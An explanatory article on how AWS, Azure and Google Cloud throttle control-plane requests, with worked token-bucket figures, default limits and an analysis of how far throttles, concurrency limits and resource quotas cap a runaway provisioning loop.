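# Cloud API request throttling as a brake on automated provisioning loops

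## What control-plane throttling is and how it differs from a resource quota

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out computers by the hour or the second. A person or a program can request one over the internet from the provider's management software. Throttling means accepting only a limited number of these requests per second or per minute and refusing the rest. The limit also applies to a program that launches machines by mistake, but how much protection this gives depends on what the throttle counts. Providers also set other limits that are easy to confuse with throttling.

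### The control plane and a loop that calls it

A cloud's control plane is its management software, the set of APIs through which programs send requests to create, describe, update, delete and list resources. The data plane is the resource at work, such as a running machine or a disk serving reads and writes. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the term "control plane" to network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane creates and distributes the routing rules.

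A small request to the control plane can trigger a lot of work. To launch a virtual machine on EC2, AWS's machine-rental service, the control plane has to find a physical host with room, allocate a network interface, prepare a disk volume, generate credentials and add firewall rules, among other things.

Azure has the same division. According to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, a customer creates a virtual machine through the control plane and logs in to it through the data plane, and existing resources stay usable even when the control plane is down. Because of this separation, a throttle can block a faulty program's new requests but can't stop the machines it has already launched, which keep running and costing money.

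A provisioning loop is a program, or an AI agent, that repeatedly asks the control plane for resources. Here is one in ten lines of Python, where `cloud` stands for any provider's programming library:

```python
import cloud
wanted = 20
launched = 0
while True:
    machines = cloud.list_machines(tag="worker")
    if len(machines) >= wanted:
        break
    cloud.launch_machine(image="worker-image", size="small")
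    launched = launched + 1
    print("launched", launched)
```

The operator wants twenty machines with the tag "worker". On each pass, the script lists the machines with that tag, stops if it finds twenty, and otherwise launches one more. But the launch command never attaches the tag, so the list is always empty and the script keeps launching machines. From the twenty-first machine on, the loop is runaway, meaning it has continued past what its operator wanted. Each request looks normal on its own because it carries valid credentials and asks for one small machine.

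### Three limits

Three kinds of limit constrain this script. Google Cloud calls them all quotas (rate, allocation and concurrent), even though they behave very differently. The terms in the left-hand column below distinguish them.

| Limit | What it counts | Google Cloud's name | How room comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Requests, or resources affected by requests, accepted per unit of time | Rate quota | Time passes |
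| Resource quota | Resources the customer holds at once | Allocation quota | The customer deletes something, or the provider raises the quota |
| Concurrency limit | Operations in progress | Concurrent quota | An operation finishes |

Google Cloud's examples show the difference. A customer who has used up a throttle of 1,000 requests per day has to wait until the next day. A customer who has 99 machines under a resource quota of 100 and asks for ten more gets an error, and will get the same error the next day. To make room for all ten, the customer has to delete nine machines. EC2 has a resource quota on vCPUs, the virtual processors by which it measures machine size. If a launch would take the customer's total in a region over the quota, the launch fails. AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* offers two remedies: use less or request an increase.

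Concurrency limits exist because some operations take a long time. Certain requests to create resources on Compute Engine, Google Cloud's machine-rental service, can run for up to an hour. By default, a project (Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources) can have 500 operations of most regional types in progress in each region, according to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine concurrent operation quotas*. Launching machines has a separate default. A project that exceeds this limit receives error 403 with the reason "rateLimitExceeded", the same code and reason it receives when it sends requests too fast, so only the error's details distinguish the two.

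For a loop, the last column of the table matters most. A program that keeps retrying will eventually get through a throttle or a concurrency limit, because time passes and operations finish without anyone intervening. Most programs do retry, because the providers' libraries do it automatically. Retrying doesn't get a program past a full resource quota, which stays full until someone changes something.

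### The token bucket

AWS throttles EC2 requests with the token bucket algorithm, and Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests* says that Azure customers began moving to the same algorithm in 2024. The provider keeps a counter, the bucket, which holds at most *B* tokens and starts full. Each accepted request removes one token. Every second the provider adds *r* tokens and discards any that do not fit. A request that arrives when the bucket is empty fails. *B* is the burst capacity, the most requests a client can make at once, and *r* is the refill rate, the fastest pace the client can sustain.

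From these rules follows a ceiling on the number of requests *N*(*t*) that the provider can accept in the first *t* seconds. The bucket held *B* tokens at the start and has received at most *rt* since, and every accepted request has used one up. So

*N*(*t*) ≤ *B* + *rt*.

A client reaches the ceiling only if it never leaves the bucket full, because tokens that arrive while the bucket is full are permanently lost. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, proves the bound more formally for data packets instead of API requests.

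AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* works through the algorithm with an action called DescribeHosts, which retrieves information about a customer's dedicated physical servers. Its bucket holds 100 tokens and refills at 20 per second. A client can make 100 such requests in one second, which empties the bucket, and can then make 20 per second for as long as it likes. If it stops altogether, the bucket is full again after five seconds. Putting *B* = 100 and *r* = 20 into the formula gives these ceilings:

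| Time since start | Most requests accepted |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 300 |
| 1 minute | 1,300 |
| 1 hour | 72,100 |
| 1 day | 1,728,100 |

Burst capacity makes up a third of the first figure and almost none of the last. Over any period long enough for a runaway loop to do serious damage, the refill rate largely determines how many requests get through.

Throttling also depends on how fast a client sends requests. Suppose a client sends 30 DescribeHosts requests per second. The bucket loses 30 tokens and gains 20 each second, so the client runs for ten seconds before AWS refuses any requests. After that, AWS accepts 20 of every 30. If the client sends only 15 per second, AWS never refuses one, however long the client runs and even if its requests are a mistake. The ten-line script above, which launches one machine at a time and waits for an answer between launches, may well be slow enough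 to avoid throttling.

In computer networks, a device that finds the bucket empty can hold the packet until a token arrives, drop it, or mark it and send it on. EC2 drops the request and returns the error code RequestLimitExceeded. AWS does not queue the request, so the client must decide whether to wait, try again or give up.

EC2 keeps a separate token bucket for each type of request, so a client that has used up its DescribeHosts tokens can still create and delete resources at full speed. Each account has its own set of buckets in each region. For a few actions, including launching machines, AWS uses a second bucket to count the machines as well as the requests.

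### The fixed window

Compute Engine instead gives each project a per-minute allowance for each group of requests, which renews at a set time. In the example in Google Cloud's *Compute Engine rate quotas and system limits*, a project that uses up its allowance at 10:00:15 has to wait until the next interval starts at 10:01:00.

This design, the fixed window, can let through a double burst at the boundary between two windows. If the allowance is 1,000 requests per minute, a client can send 1,000 at 10:00:59 and another 1,000 at 10:01:00, and the provider will accept all 2,000 within about two seconds. The documentation of Apache APISIX, open-source software that applies such limits, calls this a well-known problem and says that fixed windows remain in wide use because they are simple and need few resources. A token bucket with the same long-run rate and a capacity of 1,000 would accept about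 1,030 requests in those two seconds.

Google Cloud's general overview of quotas gives a slightly different rule, in which a per-minute allowance resets one minute after the client's first request. This hardly changes the result, because a client can send one request, wait 59 seconds, send the other 999, and then start on the next thousand a second later.

The choice between a fixed window and a token bucket makes little difference for a runaway loop. In this example, both accept at most 61,000 requests over a full hour. The hour can overlap 61 fixed windows of 1,000 requests each, and the token bucket can start with 1,000 tokens and gain 60,000 more.

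### Which limit bounds the total

The ceiling *B* + *rt* grows without limit over time, so a throttle alone can delay a loop's thousandth machine but cannot prevent it.

A concurrency limit is also, in effect, a throttle, with a rate that depends on how fast the provider works. If at most *C* operations can be in progress and each takes *d* seconds, the loop completes at most *C*/*d* per second. With 500 in progress and 30 seconds each, the loop can complete up to 1,000 a minute for as long as it runs.

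A resource quota of *Q* keeps the number of machines held at or below *Q*, however long the loop runs. A loop that alternately creates and deletes machines can still create any number of them without ever holding more than *Q*, and a loop stuck at its quota still runs up a bill for the *Q* machines it has. But of the three limits, only the quota caps the number of machines the operator finds at the end.

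AWS faced this problem with machine images. An Amazon Machine Image (AMI) is a stored template from which EC2 starts a machine, and until October 2022 there was no limit on how many an account could create. That month AWS (2022) introduced quotas, explaining that "a run-away script could potentially create tens of thousands of AMIs", with significant costs and effort to clean up. The quotas limit the total number of images, the number open to the public, and the number of parties with whom a customer can share each image. AWS (2023) extended them to its regions for US government customers in December 2023, with the same explanation.

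AWS's current published limits show why throttling would not have been enough. The request that creates an image has no separate entry in the list, so it falls into the general class of requests that create, change or delete something, which has 50 tokens and a refill of 5 per second. In one hour a script could have 50 + 5 × 3,600 = 18,050 such requests accepted, and it would pass 20,000 after about 67 minutes. A real script might go slower, since this calculation counts only the request throttle, but it could still reach "tens of thousands" in a morning.

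The quota that AWS added now caps the number of images in each region, but the cap is high. AWS's *AMI quotas in Amazon EC2* puts the default at 50,000 images per region, which the script could reach in about 2 hours and 47 minutes. It could then create as many again in another region. Images in the Recycle Bin count toward the quota, so moving images there does not make room for more.

The much smaller quota on public images has stopped people who had no runaway script. In January 2023, images of Rocky Linux, a free operating system, were missing from some AWS regions because the project had exceeded its limit of 25 public images per region. Hanlon (2023), in *AWS AMIs are not available in every region due to AWS quotas*, records the maintainer's proposed remedy, which was to write a script that requests increases. The other remedy is to remove old images. In Pagure's *Impossible to push/share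 new AMIs (CentOS Stream) due to reached quota*, a ticket about another free operating system, one participant reported removing 1,240, 797 and 1,014 of them in three successive rounds. Both cases show that a resource quota, unlike a throttle, holds until someone acts. The Rocky Linux proposal also shows how a quota can become a weaker barrier against scripts, since a script could request the increases.

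### Why providers throttle

Most of the reasons providers give for throttling concern their own systems and their other customers. AWS says it throttles EC2 requests to keep the service performing well and to share it fairly among customers. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting API throttling errors* likewise gives overall service performance as the reason for throttling Azure's machine-management requests. Google Cloud cites fairness, reducing spikes in use and preventing overload, but adds that quotas also help customers manage their own resources.

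AWS's engineering blog post *Managing and monitoring API throttling in your workloads* lists two purposes for request limits across AWS services, one of which is to protect customers from malicious code or misconfigurations that lead to unexpected charges. Throttling does this to some degree, since a slower loop leaves more time for someone to notice it. However, the reasons AWS gives for throttling EC2 requests do not include capping what a customer spends.

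EC2's limits fit the first purpose far better, though. Most requests that only read information get 20 tokens per second and most that change something get 5, which roughly matches how much work each causes the provider. Price plays no part, since a request to launch a machine uses one request token whether the machine is among the cheapest or the most expensive. The same blog post comes close to naming the runaway case when it says that resource quotas exist in part to "prevent accidental provisioning of more resources than needed".

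## How AWS limits launch and describe requests

On EC2, the launch line of the ten-line script would send a RunInstances request. AWS calls a rented machine an instance, and one RunInstances request can be for a single instance or for hundreds. EC2 checks each request against two token buckets, one for requests and one for instances.

### One launch, two buckets

The request bucket for RunInstances holds 5 tokens and gains 2 per second. Each RunInstances request takes one token, however many machines it launches. The resource bucket holds 1,000 tokens and also gains 2 per second, but a request takes one token from it for each machine. A customer can therefore launch 1,000 machines immediately. AWS's examples are one request for 1,000 machines and four requests for 250 each. After that, the customer can launch two machines per second.

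Suppose a program requests 300 machines in an account that has launched nothing all morning, so both buckets are full. The request takes one token from the request bucket, leaving 4, and 300 from the resource bucket, leaving 700. If the launch also fits within the account's vCPU quota, the machines start. The request bucket refills within a second, but the resource bucket takes 150 seconds.

Now suppose the program sends the same request three more times at once. The first two go through and leave 100 tokens in the resource bucket, enough for only 100 of the 300 machines in the third request. AWS states that EC2 limits an action when its bucket "has not yet refilled to support the next API request", but doesn't specify whether EC2 refuses the whole request or launches 100 machines.

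The number of machines a loop asks for in each request determines which bucket limits it. A loop that launches machines one at a time can empty the request bucket almost instantly. It never draws the resource bucket down by more than about five tokens, because once the request bucket is empty, EC2 accepts the loop's requests no faster than the resource bucket refills. If each pass of the loop takes half a second or longer, EC2 never refuses a request. A loop that asks for many machines in each request can launch 1,000 before the resource bucket limits it. Both loops are eventually limited to two machines per second.

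AWS does not document the order of the two checks, or whether a launch that fails because of the vCPU quota still uses tokens. It does say that each request removes a token from the request bucket, which suggests that a failed launch takes one from that bucket too. If so, a loop stuck at its vCPU quota keeps using up launch requests that other programs in the account could have made.

### The RequestLimitExceeded error

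EC2 returns RequestLimitExceeded for both limits, so the code alone does not show whether a program has sent too many requests or asked for too many machines. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon EC2 API requests using Amazon CloudWatch*, AWS also sometimes throttles customers because of an operational issue of its own, and EC2 then returns the same code with a message that mentions the issue.

Karpenter's *Monitoring Amazon EC2 API Usage* notes that the error arrives with HTTP status 503. (Karpenter is an open-source program that adds machines to a cluster when it runs short.) A 5xx status normally indicates a problem on the server, and a 4xx status a problem with the request. AWS advises programs to correct a request that fails with a 4xx error before retrying it, but to retry after a server or throttling error. A program that follows this advice therefore resends a throttled launch request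 unchanged.

When a PowerShell script hits this error while launching several machines, AWS recommends adding delays or retries to keep requests within the bucket's refill rate. This is sensible for a script that is meant to launch machines, but it would let a runaway script keep launching them as fast as EC2 allows.

### The default limits

These are the defaults for the actions that matter most to a provisioning loop. In each pair, the first number is the burst capacity and the second is the number of tokens added per second.

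| EC2 action | Request bucket | Resource bucket |
|---|---|---|
| RunInstances (launch new machines) | 5, refill 2 | 1,000, refill 2 |
| StartInstances (start stopped machines) | 5, refill 2 | 1,000, refill 2 |
| StopInstances (stop machines but keep them) | 50, refill 5 | 1,000, refill 20 |
| TerminateInstances (delete machines) | 100, refill 5 | 1,000, refill 20 |
| Ordinary describe requests | 100, refill 20 | None |
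| Unfiltered, unpaginated describe requests | 50, refill 10 | None |

AWS's documentation sites for China and Europe give identical figures, and an older version of the page gave the same sizes and refill rates for the resource buckets. However, AWS's *Troubleshooting API request errors* warns that the maximum request rate may vary across regions. AWS lists no separate request limit for StopInstances, so the general limit for actions that change something applies to it.

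The resource bucket for terminating machines refills ten times as fast as the one for launching them, at 20 per second compared with 2. If a loop is still launching at its sustained rate, an operator can therefore reduce the number of running machines by 18 per second, after an initial burst of up to 1,000 deletions. The request bucket for TerminateInstances refills at only 5 per second, so a cleanup script has to delete at least four machines per request to reach 20 per second. A script that deletes them one at a time settles at 5 per second, which is still faster than the loop's sustained launch rate.

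Stopping and starting have the same imbalance. StartInstances also has separate buckets from RunInstances, so based on the published figures, a program that both launches new machines and restarts stopped ones could add four running machines per second.

A loop uses describe requests to check which resources it already has. Seven common actions, including those that list machines, disks and network interfaces, draw on the smaller bucket when the client asks for all results at once. They draw on the larger bucket when the client filters the results or asks for them a page at a time. The ten-line script filters by tag, so it could list machines 20 times per second. It makes one list request per launch, so the launch limit slows it long before the describe limit would.

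Describe limits matter more to a program that checks its machines individually. A program that checks each of 200 machines every ten seconds makes 20 requests per second. AWS recommends waiting a few minutes before checking whether a new machine is active, then lengthening the interval between checks.

Read requests made through the EC2 console, the website where people manage their machines, have separate buckets of 100 tokens that refill at 10 per second. An operator can therefore still see the list of machines in the console after a script has used up the ordinary describe tokens. Requests to delete machines through the console have no separate allowance.

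A loop can also create resources other than machines. AWS limits only the requests for these, because only the four actions in the upper half of the table above have a resource bucket.

| EC2 action | Request bucket |
|---|---|
| Most other actions that create, change or delete something | 50, refill 5 |
| Actions that AWS classes as resource-intensive | 50, refill 5 |
| Create a disk, a disk snapshot or a network interface | 100, refill 5 |
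| Attach tags | 100, refill 10 |
| Copy a machine image | 100, refill 1 |
| Create a NAT gateway (an outbound connection for private machines) | 10, refill 1 |
| Create a VPC endpoint (a private connection to another service) | 4, refill 0.3 |
| Buy a reserved instance | 5, refill 5 |
| Buy a capacity block (GPU machines reserved for a set period) | 10, refill 0.15 |

AWS says the limit on resource-intensive actions is even lower than the general one, but the published defaults for both are the same. A loop that creates disks can sustain 5 per second, more than twice the rate for machines. Buying reserved instances, which commits the customer to one or three years of payments, has a higher refill rate than launching a machine, which the customer could delete a minute later.

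### Who shares a bucket

AWS attributes each user's requests to the underlying account, so every user and program in an account draws on the same buckets. An AI agent with its own user name and credentials therefore doesn't get a separate, smaller allowance. It can use all of the account's launch tokens in a region, and the account's other programs there must then compete with it for new ones.

Each region has separate buckets, so a loop that works in ten regions can launch machines ten times as fast as a loop in one. Separate accounts have the same effect. The Karpenter project recommends giving each cluster its own account, since clusters in the same account share its request limits. This helps a company whose clusters are slowing each other down, but it also means that a fault common to all the clusters, such as a bad configuration file, can cause launches at the full rate in every account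 at once.

Requests from third-party software count toward the limits of the customer account it manages. Requests that AWS's own services make on the customer's behalf do not, such as those made through service-linked roles, which are identities that an AWS service uses to act inside a customer's account. This exemption matters because several AWS services launch machines for their customers.

### EC2 Fleet

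With EC2 Fleet, a customer sends one request, CreateFleet, that sets a target capacity and lists acceptable machine types. EC2 chooses among them and launches enough machines to reach the target. CreateFleet has no separate request limit, so it falls under the general limit, which allows a burst of 50 requests and refills at 5 per second. RunInstances has a burst capacity of 5 requests and refills at 2 per second.

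CreateFleet doesn't appear among the actions with a resource bucket either, and AWS does not document whether the machines in a fleet use up the customer's RunInstances tokens. In *ec2 throttling and batch operations*, a question on AWS's public help forum, a customer asks whether EC2 would start 1,000 machines from a single fleet request for 2,000 and make the customer wait for the rest. The customer also asks whether tagging each machine at launch would add to the delay. Four years later the question had 957 views and no answer.

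The indirect evidence is mixed on whether a fleet launch also uses RunInstances tokens. EC2 Fleet has a service-linked role for launching machines, and launches made through it would be exempt from the customer's limits. But Karpenter's list of the requests it makes to launch machines includes both CreateFleet and RunInstances, which would fit with fleet launches using those tokens.

If fleet machines count, a runaway loop is again limited to 1,000 machines and then two per second. If they don't, the only published throttle on the loop limits requests, and a single request can be for thousands of machines. The vCPU quota would then stop the loop long before the throttle slowed it noticeably.

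RequestSpotInstances, an older way to request spare machines at a discount, has the same problem. One request can cover many machines, but AWS lists no resource bucket for it, only a request bucket of 50 with a refill of 5.

### Auto Scaling groups

An Auto Scaling group is a set of machines for which the customer sets a minimum, a maximum and a desired number. AWS launches or deletes machines to keep the group at the desired number. A program can go from ten machines to a thousand by changing that number in one request.

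AWS's *How do I keep my Auto Scaling API calls from being throttled* explains that EC2 Auto Scaling has its own throttle, again for each account and region. All of its actions share one limit, and exceeding it returns the error "Rate Exceeded". The article doesn't give the limit, but the exact number would make little difference to a loop that enlarges a group, because one accepted request can add any number of machines up to the group's maximum.

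By default, Auto Scaling launches those machines through a service-linked role, and AWS says such launches do not count toward the customer's own EC2 throttles. AWS may well limit how fast Auto Scaling can launch machines, but the customer's two RunInstances buckets do not. The group's maximum size and the vCPU quota cap the total number of machines. A program with permission to edit the group can also raise that maximum size.

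In Auto Scaling, unlike EC2, requests to read a group's status use the same allowance as requests to change its size. When a loop goes wrong, a monitoring program that checks a group too often can therefore delay the request that would shrink it. AWS advises looking for excessive describe requests when throttling occurs.

### Container tasks on ECS and Fargate

Amazon ECS runs containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need. It launches them as tasks, each made up of one or more containers that run together. A task runs either on the customer's own EC2 machines or on Fargate, where AWS supplies the computing power and the customer pays for what each task reserves.

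A client starts ECS tasks with the RunTask request. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon ECS API* lists a bucket of 100 tokens for RunTask that refills at 40 per second, 20 times the refill rate for RunInstances. Fargate also applies its own throttle to RunTask requests, so the ECS figure is an upper limit for tasks that run on Fargate.

Unlike EC2, ECS has one bucket for all the actions in a category. RunTask shares its bucket with eight other actions, including StopTask. If a runaway loop sends RunTask requests as fast as ECS accepts them, an operator trying to stop the tasks has to compete with the loop for tokens. EC2 avoids this problem because TerminateInstances has a separate bucket.

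A customer can also create an ECS service, which keeps a chosen number of tasks running, much as an Auto Scaling group keeps machines running. Requests to create, update and delete services share a bucket of 50 tokens with a refill of 5. The ECS throttling page doesn't specify whether the tasks that ECS starts for a service also use RunTask tokens.

ECS tasks that run on the customer's own machines need spare capacity there. If the customer has connected ECS to an Auto Scaling group, ECS can enlarge the group when capacity runs out, and the exemption for service-linked roles also applies to those launches. A loop that starts tasks can therefore cause EC2 launches without sending a RunInstances request.

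ECS reports throttling with the error code ThrottlingException and HTTP status 400, while EC2 uses status 503. A program that works with both services has to check the error codes, because the status alone would make ECS throttling look like a mistake in the request.

The documented limits for each way of launching are as follows.

| How the customer launches | Throttle on the customer's requests | Throttle on the machines or tasks |
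|---|---|---|
| RunInstances | 5, refill 2 | 1,000, refill 2 |
| EC2 Fleet | 50, refill 5 | Not documented |
| Auto Scaling group | One limit shared by all actions, with no figure in AWS's article | Exempt from the customer's RunInstances buckets |
| ECS RunTask | 100, refill 40, shared with eight other actions | An additional Fargate throttle on RunTask requests |
| ECS service | 50, refill 5, shared by three actions | Not documented |

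Only the first row has a published limit on machines per second. A loop that uses any other route may launch machines or tasks faster than the RunInstances figures suggest.

### Raising the limits

A customer who needs higher EC2 throttling limits opens a case with AWS Support and fills in a template that AWS provides. The customer briefly describes the use, gives the one-hour period when throttling or usage peaked, and lists the new burst capacity and refill rate for each action in each region. The customer also includes the identifiers of a few throttled requests, if available. Every action must be named because the limits apply to individual actions, not to whole categories. For the four actions with two buckets, the customer must also specify which limit to raise.

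AWS recommends asking for at most three times the existing limit in a single limit-increase request, and raising the refill rate before the burst capacity. Tripling the refill rate of the RunInstances request bucket would take it from 2 to 6 tokens per second, but the bucket holds only 5, so one token would be wasted each second. AWS therefore advises customers to raise the capacity too if the new refill rate would exceed it.

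The effect of raising one of the two RunInstances limits depends on how many machines a program requests per call. If AWS raises the resource refill rate to 6 and leaves the request refill rate at 2, a program that launches machines one at a time still gets two per second, while a program that asks for three at a time gets six.

The advice applies to each request, and AWS does not present it as a permanent ceiling. Three approved requests, each tripling the current limit, would raise a refill rate from 2 per second to 54. However, according to AWS's *Service Quotas User Guide*, AWS Support may approve a request for a higher quota, approve part of it or deny it.

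For Auto Scaling, AWS asks customers to describe their full workflow and to confirm their request rate and use of retries or exponential backoff (waiting longer after each failed attempt). The answers help AWS judge whether a program will behave well when AWS throttles it, but they don't establish whether the program has a condition that makes it stop launching machines.

Service Quotas, the AWS tool for viewing limits, also shows EC2's request throttling limits. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Service Limits Explorer* counts 1,776 EC2 entries in Service Quotas, 244 of them adjustable. The total is large partly because each action can have separate entries for request bucket capacity and refill rate.

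In November 2025, AWS (2025) announced that Service Quotas can adjust quotas automatically based on a customer's usage. This is meant to save customers from monitoring usage and requesting increases across many accounts and regions. If a customer turns it on for a limit that a runaway loop is approaching, the loop's own usage could trigger an increase.

### Lowering the limits

A customer who never needs more than ten machines might want a much smaller bucket, such as 10 tokens with a refill of one per minute, but AWS documents no way to get one. Its instructions for EC2 throttles cover only increases, and its general page on service quotas also describes how to request increases. New and experimental accounts therefore start with a throttle that allows a burst of 1,000 launches, and any tighter limit has to come from the vCPU quota.

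AWS can slow a customer's requests further, as it does during operational issues, but it lifts that throttling once it has fixed the problem. A customer who wants a permanently slower pace has to build it into the program that sends the requests, or put something between that program and EC2 to slow them.

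## How Azure and Google Cloud limit management requests

On Azure, a request to create a virtual machine has to pass two throttles. Azure Resource Manager, which receives requests to Azure's control plane, applies the first. It forwards requests within its limits to a resource provider, a service that handles one family of resources. The provider for virtual machines, Microsoft Compute, applies the second throttle. Google Cloud's Compute Engine counts each request against a per-minute quota and also limits how many operations can be in progress at once.

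### Azure Resource Manager

Resource Manager gives each principal its own token buckets. A principal is the user, role or service account in whose name a client makes a request. The buckets apply within one subscription, the unit in which Azure groups a customer's resources and bills for them. Microsoft lists these default limits:

| Type of request | Burst capacity | Refill per second |
|---|---|---|
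| Read | 250 | 25 |
| Write | 200 | 10 |
| Delete | 200 | 10 |

Creating a machine counts as a write request, so one principal can send 200 creation requests at once and 10 per second after that. Customers on free or trial plans may have lower limits.

All principals in a subscription also share larger buckets, each 15 times the size of an individual one. The shared bucket for writes holds 3,000 requests and refills at 150 per second. Resource Manager refuses a request that exceeds either the individual or the shared limit.

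An AI agent with its own service principal gets its own request allowance in Azure Resource Manager, whereas on EC2 it would share the account's buckets with other callers. If a faulty agent uses up its allowance, other programs can still send writes, because it takes at least 15 principals writing at full speed to exhaust Azure's shared buckets.

Resource Manager counts a request in the region of the client that sends it, while the resource provider counts it in the region of the resource. A loop that runs in one place and creates machines in ten regions would have ten Compute buckets, but Resource Manager would still limit it to 10 creations per second in total. Spreading a loop over regions multiplies its launch rate on EC2, but on Azure the loop would also have to send its requests from several regions or under several principals.

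### Microsoft Compute

Microsoft Compute does not distinguish between principals when it counts creation requests. It counts them for the whole subscription in each region. Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China gives these limits for individual machines:

| Request | Burst capacity | Refill per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Create a machine | 1,500 | 500 |
| Update, start or restart a machine | 1,500 | 500 |
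| Delete a machine, or stop it and release its hardware | 1,500 | 500 |
| Get information on one machine | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| List machines | 900 | 300 |

The scheme also applies outside China. KanikaS (2023) announced it to customers in general in *Introducing new compute throttling policies*, a post on Microsoft's Azure Compute blog, and gave an example that matches the Chinese documentation's limit on updates to a single machine.

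Compute adds tokens once a minute, whereas EC2 and Resource Manager add them every second. A loop that has emptied the creation bucket gets no more tokens until the next refill, which adds 500 at once.

If one principal creates machines as fast as it can, Resource Manager limits it first, to 200 at once and then 600 per minute. Compute's bucket refills at only 500 per minute, so it runs down, and in the ninth minute Compute starts to refuse requests too. From then on, the loop averages 500 machines per minute. If the loop divides its requests among eight principals, Resource Manager accepts 1,600 in the first burst. That exceeds Compute's limit of 1,500, so Compute refuses requests immediately. The long-run rate is still 500 per minute.

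A single principal can therefore use up all the creation tokens that a subscription receives in a region. The separate allowances at Resource Manager do not protect other programs, because their requests pass that first layer and then fail at the second.

Compute also keeps a small bucket for each machine. A client can send up to 12 creation requests for the same machine at once, and four per minute after that. Microsoft does this to prevent a few resources from using up the subscription's limits. The buckets slow a loop that keeps resending one failed request, but not a loop that creates new machines, because every new machine comes with a full bucket.

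On Azure, the client chooses each machine's name. If it sends a creation request with the name of a machine that already exists in the same resource group, Azure updates that machine instead of creating another. A loop can therefore keep adding machines only if it generates new names. A version of the ten-line script that used a fixed name would create no more than one machine, even with its tagging mistake.

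The script would also hit a different limit on Azure than on EC2. It lists its machines before every launch, and Compute's refill rate for lists is 300 per minute, compared with 500 for creations. If enough copies ran at once, the limit on lists would slow them first.

Deletions have their own buckets at both layers, so a loop that creates machines does not use up the tokens an operator needs to delete them. However, Compute refills the creation and deletion buckets at the same rate. An operator who deletes machines one by one can use a full bucket to get ahead of the loop briefly, but then only keeps pace with it, so on Azure the operator has to stop the loop first. EC2's resource bucket for deletions, by contrast, refills ten times as fast as the one for launches.

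Each machine also needs a network interface, which is handled by another resource provider, Microsoft.Network. It accepts 1,000 writes and deletions in five minutes, again for each subscription and region. A loop that sends a separate request to create each machine's interface would average at most 200 machines per minute, well below Compute's limit. Making two writes per machine would also halve the rate Resource Manager allows, to 300 machines per minute, but the network limit is lower.

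### The 429 response and its Retry-After header

A client that exceeds a limit at either layer receives HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests". The response includes a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait before the next request. If the client sends a request sooner, Azure does not process it and returns a new wait time.

The header makes it easy to write a program that keeps going, because each refusal includes a waiting time and the programmer does not have to work out a suitable pace. A runaway loop that waits as instructed follows Azure's rules but still creates machines as fast as the refill allows.

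Azure also reports a client's remaining allowance before the client reaches the limit. Resource Manager returns the number of remaining writes in the x-ms-ratelimit-remaining-subscription-writes header, and Compute returns a similar header that identifies the limit and gives the remaining count. Sample output in Microsoft's instructions shows 1,199 remaining writes after a customer creates one resource group.

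An operator could use these counts as an alarm, since a drop in remaining writes when little activity is expected means that something is creating or changing resources. But Resource Manager returns the number of remaining writes only in response to a write, and the number of remaining reads only in response to a read, so a monitoring program that only reads would not see the number of remaining writes.

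Some resource providers return status 429 not only when a client has sent too many requests but also for temporary problems, including an overload that the client did not cause. Microsoft.Network returns it with the code RetryableErrorDueToAnotherOperation when another operation has locked the resource. A program has to read the error details to tell these cases apart.

### The migration that began in 2024

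Until 2024, Resource Manager used hourly allowances, and some subscriptions may still have them. By default, each principal could make 1,200 writes, 15,000 deletions and 12,000 reads per hour. Microsoft's *Public Preview* introduced the token buckets, with the 250 tokens for reads that the documentation still lists.

Microsoft says the change raises the limit on writes 30-fold, on reads 7.5-fold and on deletions 2.4-fold. These figures compare hourly totals. A refill of 10 writes per second comes to 36,000 per hour, 30 times the old limit of 1,200.

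The real increase was probably smaller. Microsoft applied the old limits separately to each instance of Resource Manager. Every region has several instances, and different ones usually handled a customer's requests, so a client could often send more than 1,200 writes per hour. The new limits apply to a whole region. If a client's requests had been spread evenly over three instances, for example, it could have sent 3,600 writes per hour, and the increase would have been tenfold.

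The migration also removed an advantage for whoever has to clean up. Under the old limits, a principal could delete 12.5 times as many resources as it could create. Resource Manager now allows 10 creations and 10 deletions per second. The Retry-After value has also fallen from five minutes to one minute or less, so a throttled loop resumes sooner.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the migration is still under way. All subscriptions will eventually move and customers cannot opt out, but the documentation gives no completion date or figure for how many have moved. Customers can check a subscription by its response headers, which show the requests remaining per hour before the move and per minute after it. A count of 1,199 after a single write therefore suggests that the old limits still apply.

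Some evidence suggests that the migration is well advanced. Microsoft's *ARM Throttling* is a guide for users of Azure Service Operator, a program that repeatedly compares a customer's Azure resources with a written description and corrects any differences. The guide says that users once triggered throttling fairly easily but that this is now much less common. It says a subscription could previously send 600 creation or update requests per hour in a region. The program checked each resource four times an hour, so it could reach the limit with about 150 resources.

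That figure of 600 is half the 1,200 in Microsoft's main documentation, and the guide's new figures are also inconsistent with each other. It gives the default as 10 writes per second, or 36,000 per hour, but its worked examples assume 6,000 per hour. In one example, a program checks 2,000 resources every five minutes, which takes 24,000 requests per hour, and the guide calls throttling very likely. A refill of 10 per second would cover that hourly total, although the program could still hit the limit if it sent each round of 2,000 in a single burst. The guide also says that exact limits differ by subscription, so customers should trust the headers over any published number.

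The Compute layer changed earlier. KanikaS announced that Microsoft would introduce the one-minute token buckets region by region over several months from August 2023, replacing a mix of longer and shorter windows. The stated aims were less throttling, faster retries and shorter lockouts. These are sensible aims for customers whose programs work properly, but they also mean that a runaway loop can launch resources at a higher rate with shorter interruptions.

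### Azure scale sets

A batch request is one API request that asks for many machines. Azure's main tool for this is the Virtual Machine Scale Set, a group of machines whose size the customer sets, much like an Auto Scaling group on AWS. A client can create a scale set of many machines in one request or enlarge an existing one with an update.

| Scale set request | Burst capacity | Refill per minute |
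|---|---|---|
| Create a scale set | 375 | 125 |
| Update a scale set, including its size | 1,500 | 500 |
| Delete a scale set | 525 | 175 |

These limits apply per subscription in each region and come from the same documentation as the limits on individual machines. Each scale set also has its own bucket for updates, which holds 12 tokens and refills at four per minute. A loop that keeps enlarging one scale set can therefore do so only four times per minute in the long run, but this does little to slow growth if each request adds a hundred machines.

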